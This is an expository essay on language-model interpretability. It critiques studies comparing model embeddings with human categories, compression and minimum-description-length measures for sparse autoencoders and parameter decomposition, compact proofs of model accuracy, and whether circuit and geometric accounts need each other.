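*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models of up to 72 billion parameters with human ratings that psychologists collected in the 1970s. People had rated how typical 1,049 items were of their categories, so an orange is a typical fruit and a squash is not. There were 34 categories, including birds, fruit and furniture. The study needed the models' internal vectors, so it excluded closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

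The researchers first tested whether a model's vectors group into the human categories. They put each item into a neutral sentence such as "This is a robin", recorded its vector at every layer, and grouped the vectors with the k-means algorithm. K-means places a chosen number of centres, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats until the groups stop changing. They set the number of groups to the number of human categories, then scored the match on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

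The models scored about 0.55 on average, each at its best layer. BERT-large, a 340-million-parameter model, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. BERT is an encoder, which reads text in both directions, while most of the others are decoders, which read from left to right and predict the next token. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector, did about as well as recent models. Agreement was well above chance, but its level at the input layer is unclear. Shani and colleagues report an average of about 0.45 there, but none of the individual scores listed in their appendix reaches 0.3.

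The second test was about typicality. If a model represents a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin is, its vector for "robin" might be closer to its vector for "bird". The researchers ranked the items in this way and compared the rankings with people's. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders are identical, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated. These are some of the results for the largest set of ratings, which has 552 items:

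| Model | Correlation with typicality, input vectors | Correlation with typicality, best layer for categories |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.35 | (one vector per word) |
| CLIP text encoder | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| BERT-large | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.13 |

With this many items, even a correlation of 0.11 is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is far too weak to predict which birds people find typical. The layers that best separated categories also tended to match people's typicality judgments less well. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) repeated the test with sets of active SAE features and found correlations close to zero for most categories.

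Shani and colleagues infer that models encode flatter associations than people do, without the graded structure that puts robins at the centre of the category "bird". That may be too strong, because the test used only one readout, the cosine between two words, and a claim that information is absent depends on the readout as much as a claim that it is present. "Penguin" may be close to "bird" partly because writers often need to explain that a penguin is one. Training a probe on typicality ratings, or asking the model which bird is more typical, might give a different result.

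The input vectors of modern models are also poorly suited to this test. Llama's tokenizer splits the average item into 2.2 tokens, so the "input vector" for many words is an average of the vectors for their fragments, while Word2Vec has a vector for the whole word. Shani and colleagues report that the number of tokens doesn't correlate with their results. Still, the test shows only that typicality is hard to read from a simple measure of closeness, which counts against the idea that distance within a category corresponds to typicality.

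### Whose distances?

The study's most striking claim is that models compress concepts more efficiently than people. To test this, Shani and colleagues adapted the rate-distortion formula to score any grouping C of the items X:

cost = I(X;C) + β × (average squared distance from an item to the centre of its group)

They set β to 1. The clusters from every model had lower (better) objective values than the human categories at every number of clusters they tried. They conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve more nuance.

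The first term depends only on the sizes of the groups. For ten groups of equal size, the term is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, whatever the groups contain. If people and a model make groups of the same sizes, any difference in the total must come from the second term, whose distances the study measures in the model's own space.

For example, suppose a model places four animals on a line, with the robin at 0, the bat at 2, the penguin at 10 and the whale at 12. K-means will group the two that fly, {0, 2}, and the two that swim, {10, 12}. People divide the same animals into birds, {0, 10}, and mammals, {2, 12}. Each grouping takes 1 bit. In the model's grouping, the centres are 1 and 11, and every animal is 1 away from its centre, so the distortion is 1. In the human grouping, the centres are 5 and 7, and every animal is 5 away, so the distortion is 5² = 25. Adding the 1 bit to each distortion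 gives totals of 2 for the model's grouping and 26 for the human one.

Now suppose that people's own sense of similarity puts the robin at 0, the penguin at 2, the bat at 10 and the whale at 12. Measuring distances in that space reverses the result:

| Grouping | Bits | Distortion in the model's space | Distortion in people's space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flyers and swimmers (the model's clusters) | 1 | 1 | 25 |
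| Birds and mammals (the human categories) | 1 | 25 | 1 |

Neither grouping compresses more than the other; each is compact in the space it came from. The model's clusters have a further advantage because k-means searches for groups with the smallest squared distances, which the second term of the objective measures. Human categories can score better only if k-means finds a poor solution or if their sizes are more uneven, which lowers the first term slightly (groups of three and one take 0.81 bits, compared with 1 bit for two groups of two).

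In the paper's appendices, Shani and colleagues tried eight prompts, four ways of combining tokens, different random starts for k-means, translations into four other languages and different values of β. They also compared tokenizers, and tested encoders and decoders with matched training data. These checks make it less likely that the results depend on an accident of wording or method. But none of them scores the two groupings outside the model's own space, for example with human similarity judgements. The clusters' better score therefore shows that people's categories are not the tightest groups in a model's space, which was to be expected, since the clusters matched the human categories only partly. It doesn't show that models compress more than people, or that people trade efficiency for nuance.

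### Why human names come out as efficient

A separate line of research concludes that human categories are close to the best possible compromise. Its main evidence comes from the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 coloured chips. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, added data from American English and treated naming as a game. A speaker has a colour in mind and says a word, and a listener has to work out the colour from the word. An efficient language minimises

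I(M;W) − β I(W;Y)

where M is the colour the speaker means, W is the word, and Y is the colour as it might appear in the environment. The first term is the complexity of the vocabulary, and I(W;Y) is its accuracy. A language with a single colour word has no complexity and no accuracy. One with a different word for every chip would be as accurate as possible but would use about 8.4 bits per word if all the chips came up equally often.

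To measure accuracy, the researchers represented each colour as a probability distribution concentrated on similar colours in a standard three-dimensional model of human colour perception. Mistaking one green for a similar green therefore reduces accuracy only a little, while mistaking green for red reduces it a lot. They calculated the highest accuracy that any vocabulary could achieve at each level of complexity, and all the languages were close to this limit. Changing β alone produced artificial vocabularies that resembled many of the real ones, with more colour categories as β increased.

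Colour might be a special case, because perception gives it a simple structure. In *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019), Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues therefore tested the names that Dutch and French speakers gave to 192 household containers, such as bottles, boxes and tubes. There is no standard space for containers, so the researchers built one from a separate task, in which 65 Dutch speakers sorted pictures of the containers into piles. Both languages were again close to the limit.

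This study also included a kind of control missing from Shani and colleagues' work. For each language, the researchers made 10,000 fake naming systems by keeping the pattern of word use but shuffling which containers it applied to. The real systems had inefficiency scores of 0.16 for Dutch and 0.18 for French, compared with averages of 0.29 and 0.31 for the shuffled ones, and each real system was more efficient than all 10,000 of its shuffled versions. One weakness is that the researchers used the same naming data to estimate how often people need to talk about each container. When they assumed instead that all containers come up equally often, the fit was worse but the conclusion was similar.

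The evidence for animals is less detailed. The researchers derived optimal vocabularies with two, three and four categories from features that Dutch speakers had listed for 113 animals. Fish separated from the other animals first, then worms and insects, and then birds from mammals. A survey of 144 languages suggests a partly similar order for the development of animal terms, but the worms and insects separated too early and snakes never got a category. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) lists similar findings of efficiency for pronouns and grammatical markers of number and tense.

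Xie and Alanwar also repeat the claim that models compress harder than people do. The two lines of research measure different things, so they can't be combined to show that people are efficient when they name colours but inefficient when they classify birds. The naming studies measure how well a listener could recover what a speaker meant, using errors in a space based on human perception or human sorting. Shani and colleagues measure how tightly items cluster in a model's vectors, without a listener. The naming studies also compare each language with the best vocabulary for its own balance of complexity and accuracy, whereas Shani and colleagues fix that balance at β = 1 for everyone.

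*Evolution and Compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2026) applied the human measure to language models by asking them to name colours in English. The models varied widely, and larger ones trained to follow instructions were closer to English speakers and more efficient. The models might have been copying colour terms from their training data, so Imel and Zaslavsky also gave them invented vocabularies that assigned words to colours at random. A model learned from examples in its prompt, and its answers became the examples for the next round. Over many rounds, the vocabularies became more efficient, as they do when people perform the same task. Only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the full range of human solutions, while the other models settled on simple vocabularies with few distinctions. On this test, some models share a human tendency towards efficient categories, but the test measures the words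 they produce, not their activations.

An efficient vocabulary doesn't imply compact activations. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021), pairs of small networks played a colour-discrimination game and developed vocabularies that balanced accuracy and complexity much as human ones do. This balance depended on the networks sending each other discrete symbols. Activations are continuous, so one layer can pass the next a shade between blue and green without reducing it to a single word.

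Researchers have not yet settled what makes vocabularies efficient. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2024) reports that neural networks developed efficient, human-like colour names when they both communicated and learned from earlier generations, but not when they did only one. Imel and Zaslavsky found that repeated learning alone increased efficiency, although their models had already learned from a vast amount of human communication.

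### Do models compress as they learn?

In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) tried to use the information bottleneck to measure what a language model keeps while it processes ordinary text. The naming studies and the clusters don't measure this. In their version, X is the text up to and including the current token, Y is the text that follows, and Z is the model's activations. Almost every long passage is unique, so they couldn't estimate probabilities for whole contexts. Instead, they used only the last one to four tokens of X and paired them with the same number of tokens from the start of Y.

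Entropy is difficult to estimate for activations because each one consists of thousands of numbers. The estimator scales each activation to a length of 1 and compares it with 100 randomly chosen directions. It then gives each direction a share of the activation, with larger shares for closer directions. Averaging the shares over all tokens gives a probability distribution, whose entropy is easy to calculate. The mutual information between the activations and the current token is this entropy minus the average entropy among activations for the same token.

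Suppose there are two directions instead of 100, and that half the tokens are "cat", with shares of (0.9, 0.1), and half are "dog", with shares of (0.1, 0.9). The overall average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy for each word alone is about 0.47 bits, so the activations carry about 0.53 bits of information about which word it is. If the shares changed to (0.6, 0.4) for "cat" and (0.4, 0.6) for "dog", the activations would carry only about 0.03 bits, and the model would seem to have lost most of the difference between the words.

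The researchers applied this to versions of OLMo2, a family of open models, saved at different points in training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about both the current token and the next one rose at first. Then, as the model's predictions improved more slowly, it lost information about the current token but kept information about the next one. For contexts of three or four tokens, both kinds of information fell in this second phase. Conklin and colleagues suggest that long stretches of text before and after a given point are so alike that a model can't discard information about one without losing information about the other.

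Shani and colleagues saw a similar slowdown in an earlier 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Agreement with human categories rose quickly over the first 100,000 training steps and slowly after that, while the layer with the best agreement moved from near the end of the model towards the middle.

Tishby and Zaslavsky predicted this pattern of expansion followed by compression for neural networks in 2015, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported it in 2017 in small networks that classified handwritten digits. But as Conklin and colleagues acknowledge, other researchers found in 2019 that the compression phase could depend on which nonlinear function a network uses, and that networks can generalise without compressing. These findings already gave reason to doubt that compression is a general law of learning.

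The new results don't remove that doubt. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 model also compressed, but the 1-billion-parameter one completed the first phase, then wavered and slowly moved away from the optimum. SmolLM2, another small model, also failed to approach it. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because in the older Pythia family the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed while the 6.9-billion-parameter one was still expanding late in training. Conklin and colleagues note that Pythia trained on far less text, about 7.5% as much as the smallest OLMo2 model. They suggest that the smaller Pythia model saw so little data that it could compress it, and that the larger one hadn't trained for long enough. Both explanations are plausible, but Conklin and colleagues proposed them after seeing the results.

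The "optimum" is an upper bound that models may be unable to reach. No model can exceed the line I(Z;Y) = I(X;Z), because one bit about the input can yield at most one bit about the output. Conklin and colleagues measure a model's closeness to this line as I(Z;Y) divided by I(X;Z), which they call its optimality. The true limit can be lower than the line, because some of what a model must keep to predict the next words may not be purely predictive. Computing that limit exactly for natural language would itself seem to need a language model, and the researchers' calculations stopped working for vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. A ratio of 0.8 could therefore mean that a fifth of what the model keeps is useless for prediction, or that 0.8 is the highest ratio possible for natural language.

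The estimate falls when the vectors for different inputs point in more similar directions, as judged by 100 coarse reference points. It ignores the vectors' lengths. A fall doesn't necessarily mean that the network has lost information, since a precise enough readout could in principle still distinguish inputs whose vectors differ only slightly. Using 50 reference points, or text from other sources, changed the numbers but not the two-phase pattern. The trend is therefore credible as a description of the geometry of the activations, but less credible as an exact measure of how much information the model has lost.

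A model can compress its training text better by memorising sentences, without learning better categories. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language of six-word sentences, with 60 words divided into six categories of ten. A model that gives every word equal probability needs 6 × log₂ 60, or about 35.4 bits, per sentence. One that has learned the categories and their order needs about 20.9 bits, and any further reduction must come from memorising which sentences were in the training data.

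Early in training, the number of bits needed to encode a sentence fell towards 20.9 for both familiar and new sentences, so the models were learning categories. In the largest model, the number later dropped below 20.9 for familiar sentences but rose for new ones. The model was compressing its training data better while losing the categories that had let it generalise. These models saw the same small dataset repeatedly, whereas large language models often see each text only once, so this need not happen to them. But the result shows that we can't tell from a falling bit count alone whether a model has learned concepts.

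### Does better compression go with better performance?

Conklin and colleagues compared 47 open models from six families on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. Models that compressed more, keeping less information about the current token, performed somewhat better (a correlation of −0.38). Information about the next token had almost no relationship with performance (0.08). The ratio of the two, called optimality, had a correlation of 0.52 with performance. They measured compression on ordinary web text, so the benchmarks themselves can't explain the result.

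Shani and colleagues found no such relationship, and conclude that efficient compression doesn't predict what a model can do. The correlation between their cost and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was −0.20. Because a lower cost is better, a negative correlation is what one would expect if compression helped, but this one could easily be chance (p = 0.51).

Part of the disagreement may be due to the small sample Shani and colleagues used for this test. With only 13 models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so they could have missed a relationship as strong as the one Conklin and colleagues found.

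The more important difference is that a model scores better on their measure by putting nouns in tight clusters, whether or not the distinctions it keeps help to predict anything. If a model lost the difference between "hot" and "cold", its clusters of adjectives might become tighter, but its predictions would get worse. Among Conklin and colleagues' compression measures, too, the best predictor was how much of the retained information was useful for prediction, not how little the model retained.

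The compression score is also hard to compare between models. Doubling every coordinate in a model's space would quadruple the squared distances without changing the clusters or the number of bits, so the score depends on the scale of the vectors unless researchers first adjust for it. The published scores seem to vary more with model family than with ability. Four Gemma models score between 2.26 and 2.47, but their MMLU accuracy ranges from 37% to 72%. Two 8-billion-parameter Llama models score about 1.3, with MMLU accuracy of 65% and 68%.

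The correlation of 0.52 that Conklin and colleagues report accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the models' rankings. Models from the same family share data and methods, so the 47 models are not independent tests. Better training might also improve both compression and performance without one causing the other. Optimality did not predict instruction following (0.07).

The kind of information the models kept mattered too. Conklin and colleagues measured how much information the activations contain about whether people preferred or rejected a response. This measure correlated with overall performance at 0.76, higher than any of the compression measures, and it did predict instruction following (0.39). In better models, a smaller share of the information was about the current token and a larger share was about the few tokens before it. That fits the way meaning changes with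 context. Knowing whether the previous word was "river" or "savings" helps a model predict what follows "bank".

### What a kept distinction is about

Compression can explain why a model or a language makes some distinctions and not others. It keeps a distinction if the improvement in prediction or communication justifies the extra bits it requires. A higher β justifies finer distinctions, which is why the artificial colour vocabularies gained categories as β rose. The same trade-off might lead a model to drop the exact wording of a sentence but keep its topic.

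However, the number of bits doesn't identify what a distinction is about. The representation that separates apples and pears from hammers and saws keeps 1 bit. That bit could be labelled fruit against tools, edible against inedible, or things that grow against things that people make, just as the activity of a feature can fit several labels. The colour studies are about colour because Zaslavsky and colleagues built human colour perception into the measure of accuracy. With another choice of Y, the same formula would apply to containers or animals.

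A systematic mistake also doesn't lower mutual information, as the case of the prism glasses showed. If an English speaker had learned "red" and "green" the wrong way round, the speaker's vocabulary would be just as complex as anyone else's and, by the bottleneck's measure, just as accurate, even though it would be false for the speaker to say that the grass is red.

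## Does the shortest description of a model reveal its real parts?

The bottleneck studies counted the bits that a model or a language keeps about its input. The minimum description length principle (MDL) instead favours the shortest description of the model itself, counting any dictionary needed to decode it. Some researchers go further and treat the pieces of a very short description as the model's real parts.

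Suppose a researcher uses an SAE to send a colleague a model's activations, one token at a time. The SAE's dictionary has 16,384 directions, and 20 of them are active on a typical token. Since 16,384 is 2¹⁴, naming one direction takes 14 bits and naming 20 takes about 280. Sending each direction's strength at 7 bits adds 140, for a total of about 420 bits per token. The colleague also needs the dictionary. If each direction is a list of 768 numbers at 8 bits each, the dictionary takes about 100 million bits. That adds 100 bits per token if the researcher sends activations for a million tokens, and 0.1 if she sends them for a billion.

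Doubling the dictionary adds one bit to the name of each direction. Naming 20 active directions at 21 bits each takes 420 bits, and naming 19 at 22 bits each takes 418, so the larger dictionary is worth having only if it uses at least one fewer active direction per token.

### Choosing the size of an SAE

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed this way of comparing SAEs. Ignoring the dictionary, they put the cost per token at no more than about

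L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

where L₀ is the number of active directions, B is the number of bits for each strength, and D is the size of the dictionary. A published SAE for GPT-2 has 25,000 directions, of which 65 are active on an average token, so it needs about 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 numbers of the activation directly, at 7 bits each, would take 5,376.

At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, with only one entry active at a time. The paper gives a description length of 13,993 bits, but it gets this by multiplying the 7 bits for the entry's strength by the 1,999 bits for its name. The formula requires adding them, which gives 2,006 bits. The SAE's description is still shorter, although the comparison favors the SAE by allowing it some error, and it misses 7% of the variation in the activations.

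To choose a width, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. The narrow ones described each image with many small fragments, and the widest ones had features that looked like whole digits from the dataset. The shortest description came from an SAE of intermediate width, whose features were pen strokes that several digits share. Choosing the SAE with the fewest active features would have meant choosing one whose features looked like whole digits. The experiment used images, but the same problem arises in language models, because wider SAEs tend to split one feature into many narrow ones.

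For example, suppose that 10% of texts are in French and 10% mention dogs, independently of each other. An SAE can use two features, "French" and "dogs", or three: "French without dogs", "dogs without French" and "both". The three-feature version always has fewer active features on average, here 0.19 per text instead of 0.20. But recording which features are active takes 0.95 bits per text with three features and 0.94 with two, so two features are slightly better by MDL. If both rates stayed at 10% but 90% of French texts mentioned dogs, three features would take only 0.60 bits and two would still take 0.94. By this measure, a combination should have its own feature only if it is common enough.

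### Splitting up the weights

An SAE describes the states a model computes, while parameter decomposition describes the weights that compute them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with the example of a network that knows the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may belong to many neurons in several layers. Removing them should change the network's output only on texts that depend on the fact.

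The method divides the weights into components that add up to the original weights. The network should need as few components as possible on any one input, and each component should be as simple as possible. Braun and colleagues argue that components meeting all three conditions would count as the network's mechanisms.

The simplest piece of a weight matrix has rank one. It measures how far the incoming vector extends along one direction and outputs a second vector scaled by that amount. Suppose a matrix turns (a, b) into (3b, 2a). We can split it into a piece that outputs (0, 2a) and a piece that outputs (3b, 0). We can also split it into a piece that outputs (a + b) × (1.5, 1) and a piece that outputs (a − b) × (−1.5, 1). Both splits add up to the original matrix, and all four pieces have rank one. But if every input has the form (a, 0) or (0, b), the first split needs one piece per input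 and the second needs two, so the first is the better decomposition.

Braun and colleagues' method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, starts with a set of components, each as large as the whole network. For every input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output, runs the network with only the top few, and adjusts those components so that the output matches the original network's. Training also penalises complicated components and any difference between the sum of all the components and the original weights. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, including one that computes more functions than it has neurons.

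The earlier method used a great deal of memory, worked only if researchers guessed roughly how many components each input needs, and relied on gradients, which can misjudge a component's importance. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) therefore switched to rank-one pieces of single matrices, called subcomponents, and trained small networks to predict each subcomponent's "causal importance" for each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its importance and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 0.2 might be reduced to anything from 20% to 100% of its strength, while one with an importance of 1 stays intact. The output must stay the same under these changes, and a penalty keeps the importance values low. This version handled harder networks than the earlier method, though all of them were still toy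 networks.

### A small language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed all of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters except the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Their main change was to add an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the most damaging combination of reductions to supposedly unimportant subcomponents, which random sampling rarely produces. They train the decomposition to withstand the reductions the optimiser finds.

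The decomposition has 9,972 subcomponents in use, and the model needs about 205 of them at each position in a text. Bushnaq and colleagues tested the decomposition by running the model with different parts of it. The last column of the table gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it predicted text as well as each version did.

| Weights in use | Prediction error (loss) | Equivalent share of training |
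|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The important subcomponents alone thus give a working but noticeably worse language model. Some combinations of the "unimportant" subcomponents clearly matter too, because an adversarial search for harmful reductions does far more damage. After 20 search steps, the KL divergence from the original model's outputs (0 means identical probabilities) was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40. Guessing evenly among all 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8, so by then the model was assigning very low probabilities to tokens that were likely under the original.

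The adversary was most informative in a study of one sentence, "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the fewest subcomponents that could produce this prediction and found six, which form two paths. One carries information from "princess" to the position of "lost" through attention in layer 3. The other starts from "lost" and promotes pronouns. With these six alone, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, and they also worked for "The lady lost her crown".

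The six subcomponents are an important part of the computation, but they leave out most of the rest. When the adversary could partly restore the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search for a set that could withstand the adversary kept 150 subcomponents, including ones that hold back competing predictions, and even then the probability fell to 0.443 in the worst case. The 150 still include the two main paths, and removing one subcomponent at the end of the "princess" path from the full model changed its top prediction to "his".

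### How large should a part be?

A mechanism can involve several matrices, so rank-one pieces may be too small to count as whole parts. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore group subcomponents that tend to be important together. One group, for example, combines pieces from layers 1 and 2 that respond to opening angle brackets. They choose the groups by minimising a description length:

cost = Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

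Here k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of tokens on which group i is important, and rᵢ is the number of rank-one pieces in group i. The first term in the brackets is the description length for naming a group, and the second is the description length for its contents. α sets the weight given to the contents.

Suppose there are 8,192 groups, so that a name takes 13 bits. Two single-piece groups are each important on 100 tokens, 60 of which they share. If we keep them apart, we pay for 200 uses of one piece. If we merge them, we pay for 140 uses of two pieces:

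| α | Cost apart | Cost merged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 × (13 + 1) = 2,800 | 140 × (13 + 2) = 2,100 |
| 20 | 200 × (13 + 20) = 6,600 | 140 × (13 + 40) = 7,420 |

Merging gives the shorter description whenever α is below 9.75, so whether the same two pieces count as one part or two depends on a number the researcher sets. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't tune α carefully. Little in their paper depends on α, because they could usually interpret single subcomponents and rarely used the groups.

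### Proofs that understanding makes shorter

Length can also be measured for proofs about a model, where the standard of success is clearer. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked how much work it takes to prove that a model reaches a certain accuracy. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The models averaged 99.9% accuracy.

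Anyone can prove this by running a model on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, which takes roughly 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. Understanding how the model works makes a shorter proof possible. These models put about 3.4 times as much attention on a number as on the next smaller one, then copy whatever they attend to, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. Gross and colleagues proved that, in a network of this type, it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers. For example, checking the inputs made from 63, 7 and 12 and those made from 63, 7 and 40 certifies the input 12, 40, 63, 7. This proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of 95%.

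Proofs that relied more on the explanation were shorter still, at about 2²¹ operations, but the best of them guaranteed only 70%. A proof has to allow for the worst case in anything it leaves out. The explanation treats attention as depending only on the size of each number, which is nearly but not exactly true, and these small errors can add up across the calculation. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be better for models that fitted this simplified account of attention more closely.

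*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for scoring an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. A short but wrong explanation gives a poor guarantee, so an explanation can't score well just by leaving things out. But someone must first specify what counts as a right answer, which is easy when the task is to find the largest of four numbers and much harder for ordinary text. The method has also worked only on very small models, and errors are likely to accumulate more with more layers.

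### From "shorter" to "real"

Shortness alone is not evidence that a part is real, as the six subcomponents for "her" show. What counts as short also depends on the code. In the example of French texts and dogs, two features gave a shorter description than three because MDL counted the bits for each feature separately. A code that used the fact that the three features never occur together would need exactly as many bits as the best code for the two, since either set can be worked out from the other. Ayonrinde and colleagues defend counting features separately because people need to understand them one at a time. That is a good reason to prefer a description, but it depends on the readers rather than the model.

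Bushnaq and colleagues raise a similar problem with their own method. It shortens the list of weights that the model needs on each input, but they want a short account of the computation, including how the pieces interact in the nonlinear functions. They have no general measure of how simple a computation is. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a rival method that also looks for sparsely used directions among the weights, but reconstructs gradients instead of weights.

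The best split also depends on the inputs. If the matrix that turns (a, b) into (3b, 2a) only received inputs such as (2, 2) and (2, −2), the split into a + b and a − b would become the better one, even though the weights would be the same. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, found a practical version of this problem when they decomposed a 12-layer model using just two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers conventionally complete with "np" and "pd". The components reproduced the model's answers to both prompts, but removing any of them disrupted its predictions on unrelated text.

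To fix this, they added ordinary text to the training and let one large leftover component handle everything that the two prompts don't use. Removing the components specific to either prompt then erased that prompt's completion and left other text almost unchanged. They also swapped what the two components in each of two pairs write, while keeping what each component reads. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". The training had not prepared the components for this swap, so its success is better evidence than any count of bits that they are working parts.

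Defenders of parameter decomposition can reply that they never relied on description length alone. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a decomposition with a separate component for every text in the training data, each built to reproduce the model's output on that text. Only one component would be needed at a time, but the whole set would be a lookup table that explains nothing. Their method rules this out because it requires the output to stay the same when any combination of the unneeded components is present, and here the components for other texts would interfere. Consistent with this, the number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers varied the number available eightfold, whereas the number of features in transcoders grew with dictionary size.

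The dependence on α is also less damaging than it looks. A hand and a finger are both real parts of a body, whichever one we choose to list. The disagreement between repeated runs is more serious. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starting points, the best-matching directions in two runs had an average cosine of only about 0.5, compared with 0.13 for untrained directions and 0.81 for one type of transcoder. They suggest that there may be a range of equally faithful decompositions rather than a single correct one.

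In that case, calling a component "real" can still mean that it does a separate job, which researchers can remove or redirect without disturbing the rest, but not that it belongs to the only correct list of parts. The claim must also include the inputs and the purpose. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Nina describes compression as choosing the signals one cares about and discarding the rest as noise, and is confident that researchers know which signals those are. A commenter replied that whether they know this is the very point in doubt.

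### A meaning or only a function?

Unlike a representation, which is an activation pattern, a subcomponent is a piece of the weights. It works like a rule that adds a certain vector to the extent that the state points in one direction. Some of these rules have no subject matter. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, two subcomponents in layer 1 work together to direct attention to recent tokens, and they are important at nearly every position, whatever the text is about. Once we know this, there is no further question about what they mean.

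It is less clear what the subcomponents for "princess" represent. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the path through layer 3 carries "femaleness", and some of its subcomponents do respond to women's names and other words about women. But one of them is also active in scientific text, and the pronoun experiments would have had the same results if the path carried only "expect *her* and not *his*". Testing whether the model also needs this path to continue "The princess grew up and became" with "queen" could help separate the two explanations. If it did, that would suggest the path carries information about a category and not just a pronoun.

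Description length is also no better than mutual information at detecting a systematic mistake. After Vigouroux and Sharkey's swap, the model had the same number of components, each as simple as before, but it no longer abbreviated numpy the way Python programmers do.

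## Why might circuits and geometry need each other?

The components that let a model complete "import numpy as" with "np" read one direction in its activations and write another. A description of such a component has to include both the rule it applies and the states it works on. Some researchers think the same is true of whole models, and therefore that accounts of circuits and of geometry are each incomplete without the other. Their arguments vary in strength.

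### Data structures and operations

Goodfire compares a network to ordinary software, where a program keeps its data in structures such as stacks and lookup tables, and its operations turn old structures into new ones. On this view, the shapes in activation space are the network's data structures. Studying only the computation is then like trying to work out how a laptop sorts numbers without knowing what bits are. Goodfire argues that researchers could make progress this way but could never reach a full explanation.

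Computation clearly takes in representations and produces new ones, but understanding an operation may not require knowing the format of its data. For example, anyone can learn a sorting procedure (compare two neighbours, swap them if they are in the wrong order, repeat) without learning how a laptop stores numbers. Similarly, Wang and colleagues worked out the steps that lead GPT-2 to "Mary" without describing the shape that names form in activation space.

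The format matters when it changes the result. A laptop that stores 9, 10 and 100 as text will sort them as 10, 100, 9, because it compares their first characters first. The same procedure would sort them as 9, 10, 100 if they were stored as numbers, so only the format explains the odd order. The format can also change how much work is left for the circuit. If a model represents the months as points on a circle, it can find the month four after November by turning 120 degrees, which leads to March. If it represents them as points on a straight line, moving four steps from November leads to month 15, and the model needs another operation to get back to month 3.

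A geometric account also needs an account of computation. Goodfire trained a small model to predict the next image of a car in a valley, given the car's current state and a random push to the left or right. The vectors for images of the car in different places formed a curved string. When the researchers moved a vector along the string, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hill. When they moved it in a straight line, the image became garbled or the car jumped somewhere else. The experiment is good evidence that the string represents the car's position, but it doesn't explain how the model combines position, momentum and the push to work out where the car will go next.

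### What a picture of the activations can miss

Geometry can also give a wrong impression of what a model computes. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about a string of zeros and ones. One question was easy, because a weighted sum of the inputs gives the answer, and the other was highly nonlinear. The network answered both perfectly on new inputs, and it read out both answers in the same way from the layer just before the output. Yet the answer to the easy question explained over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the answer to the hard one explained only about 5%.

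Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to visualize activations, finds the directions along which they vary most. Here the top components showed clear clusters for the easy feature but no clear trace of the hard one.

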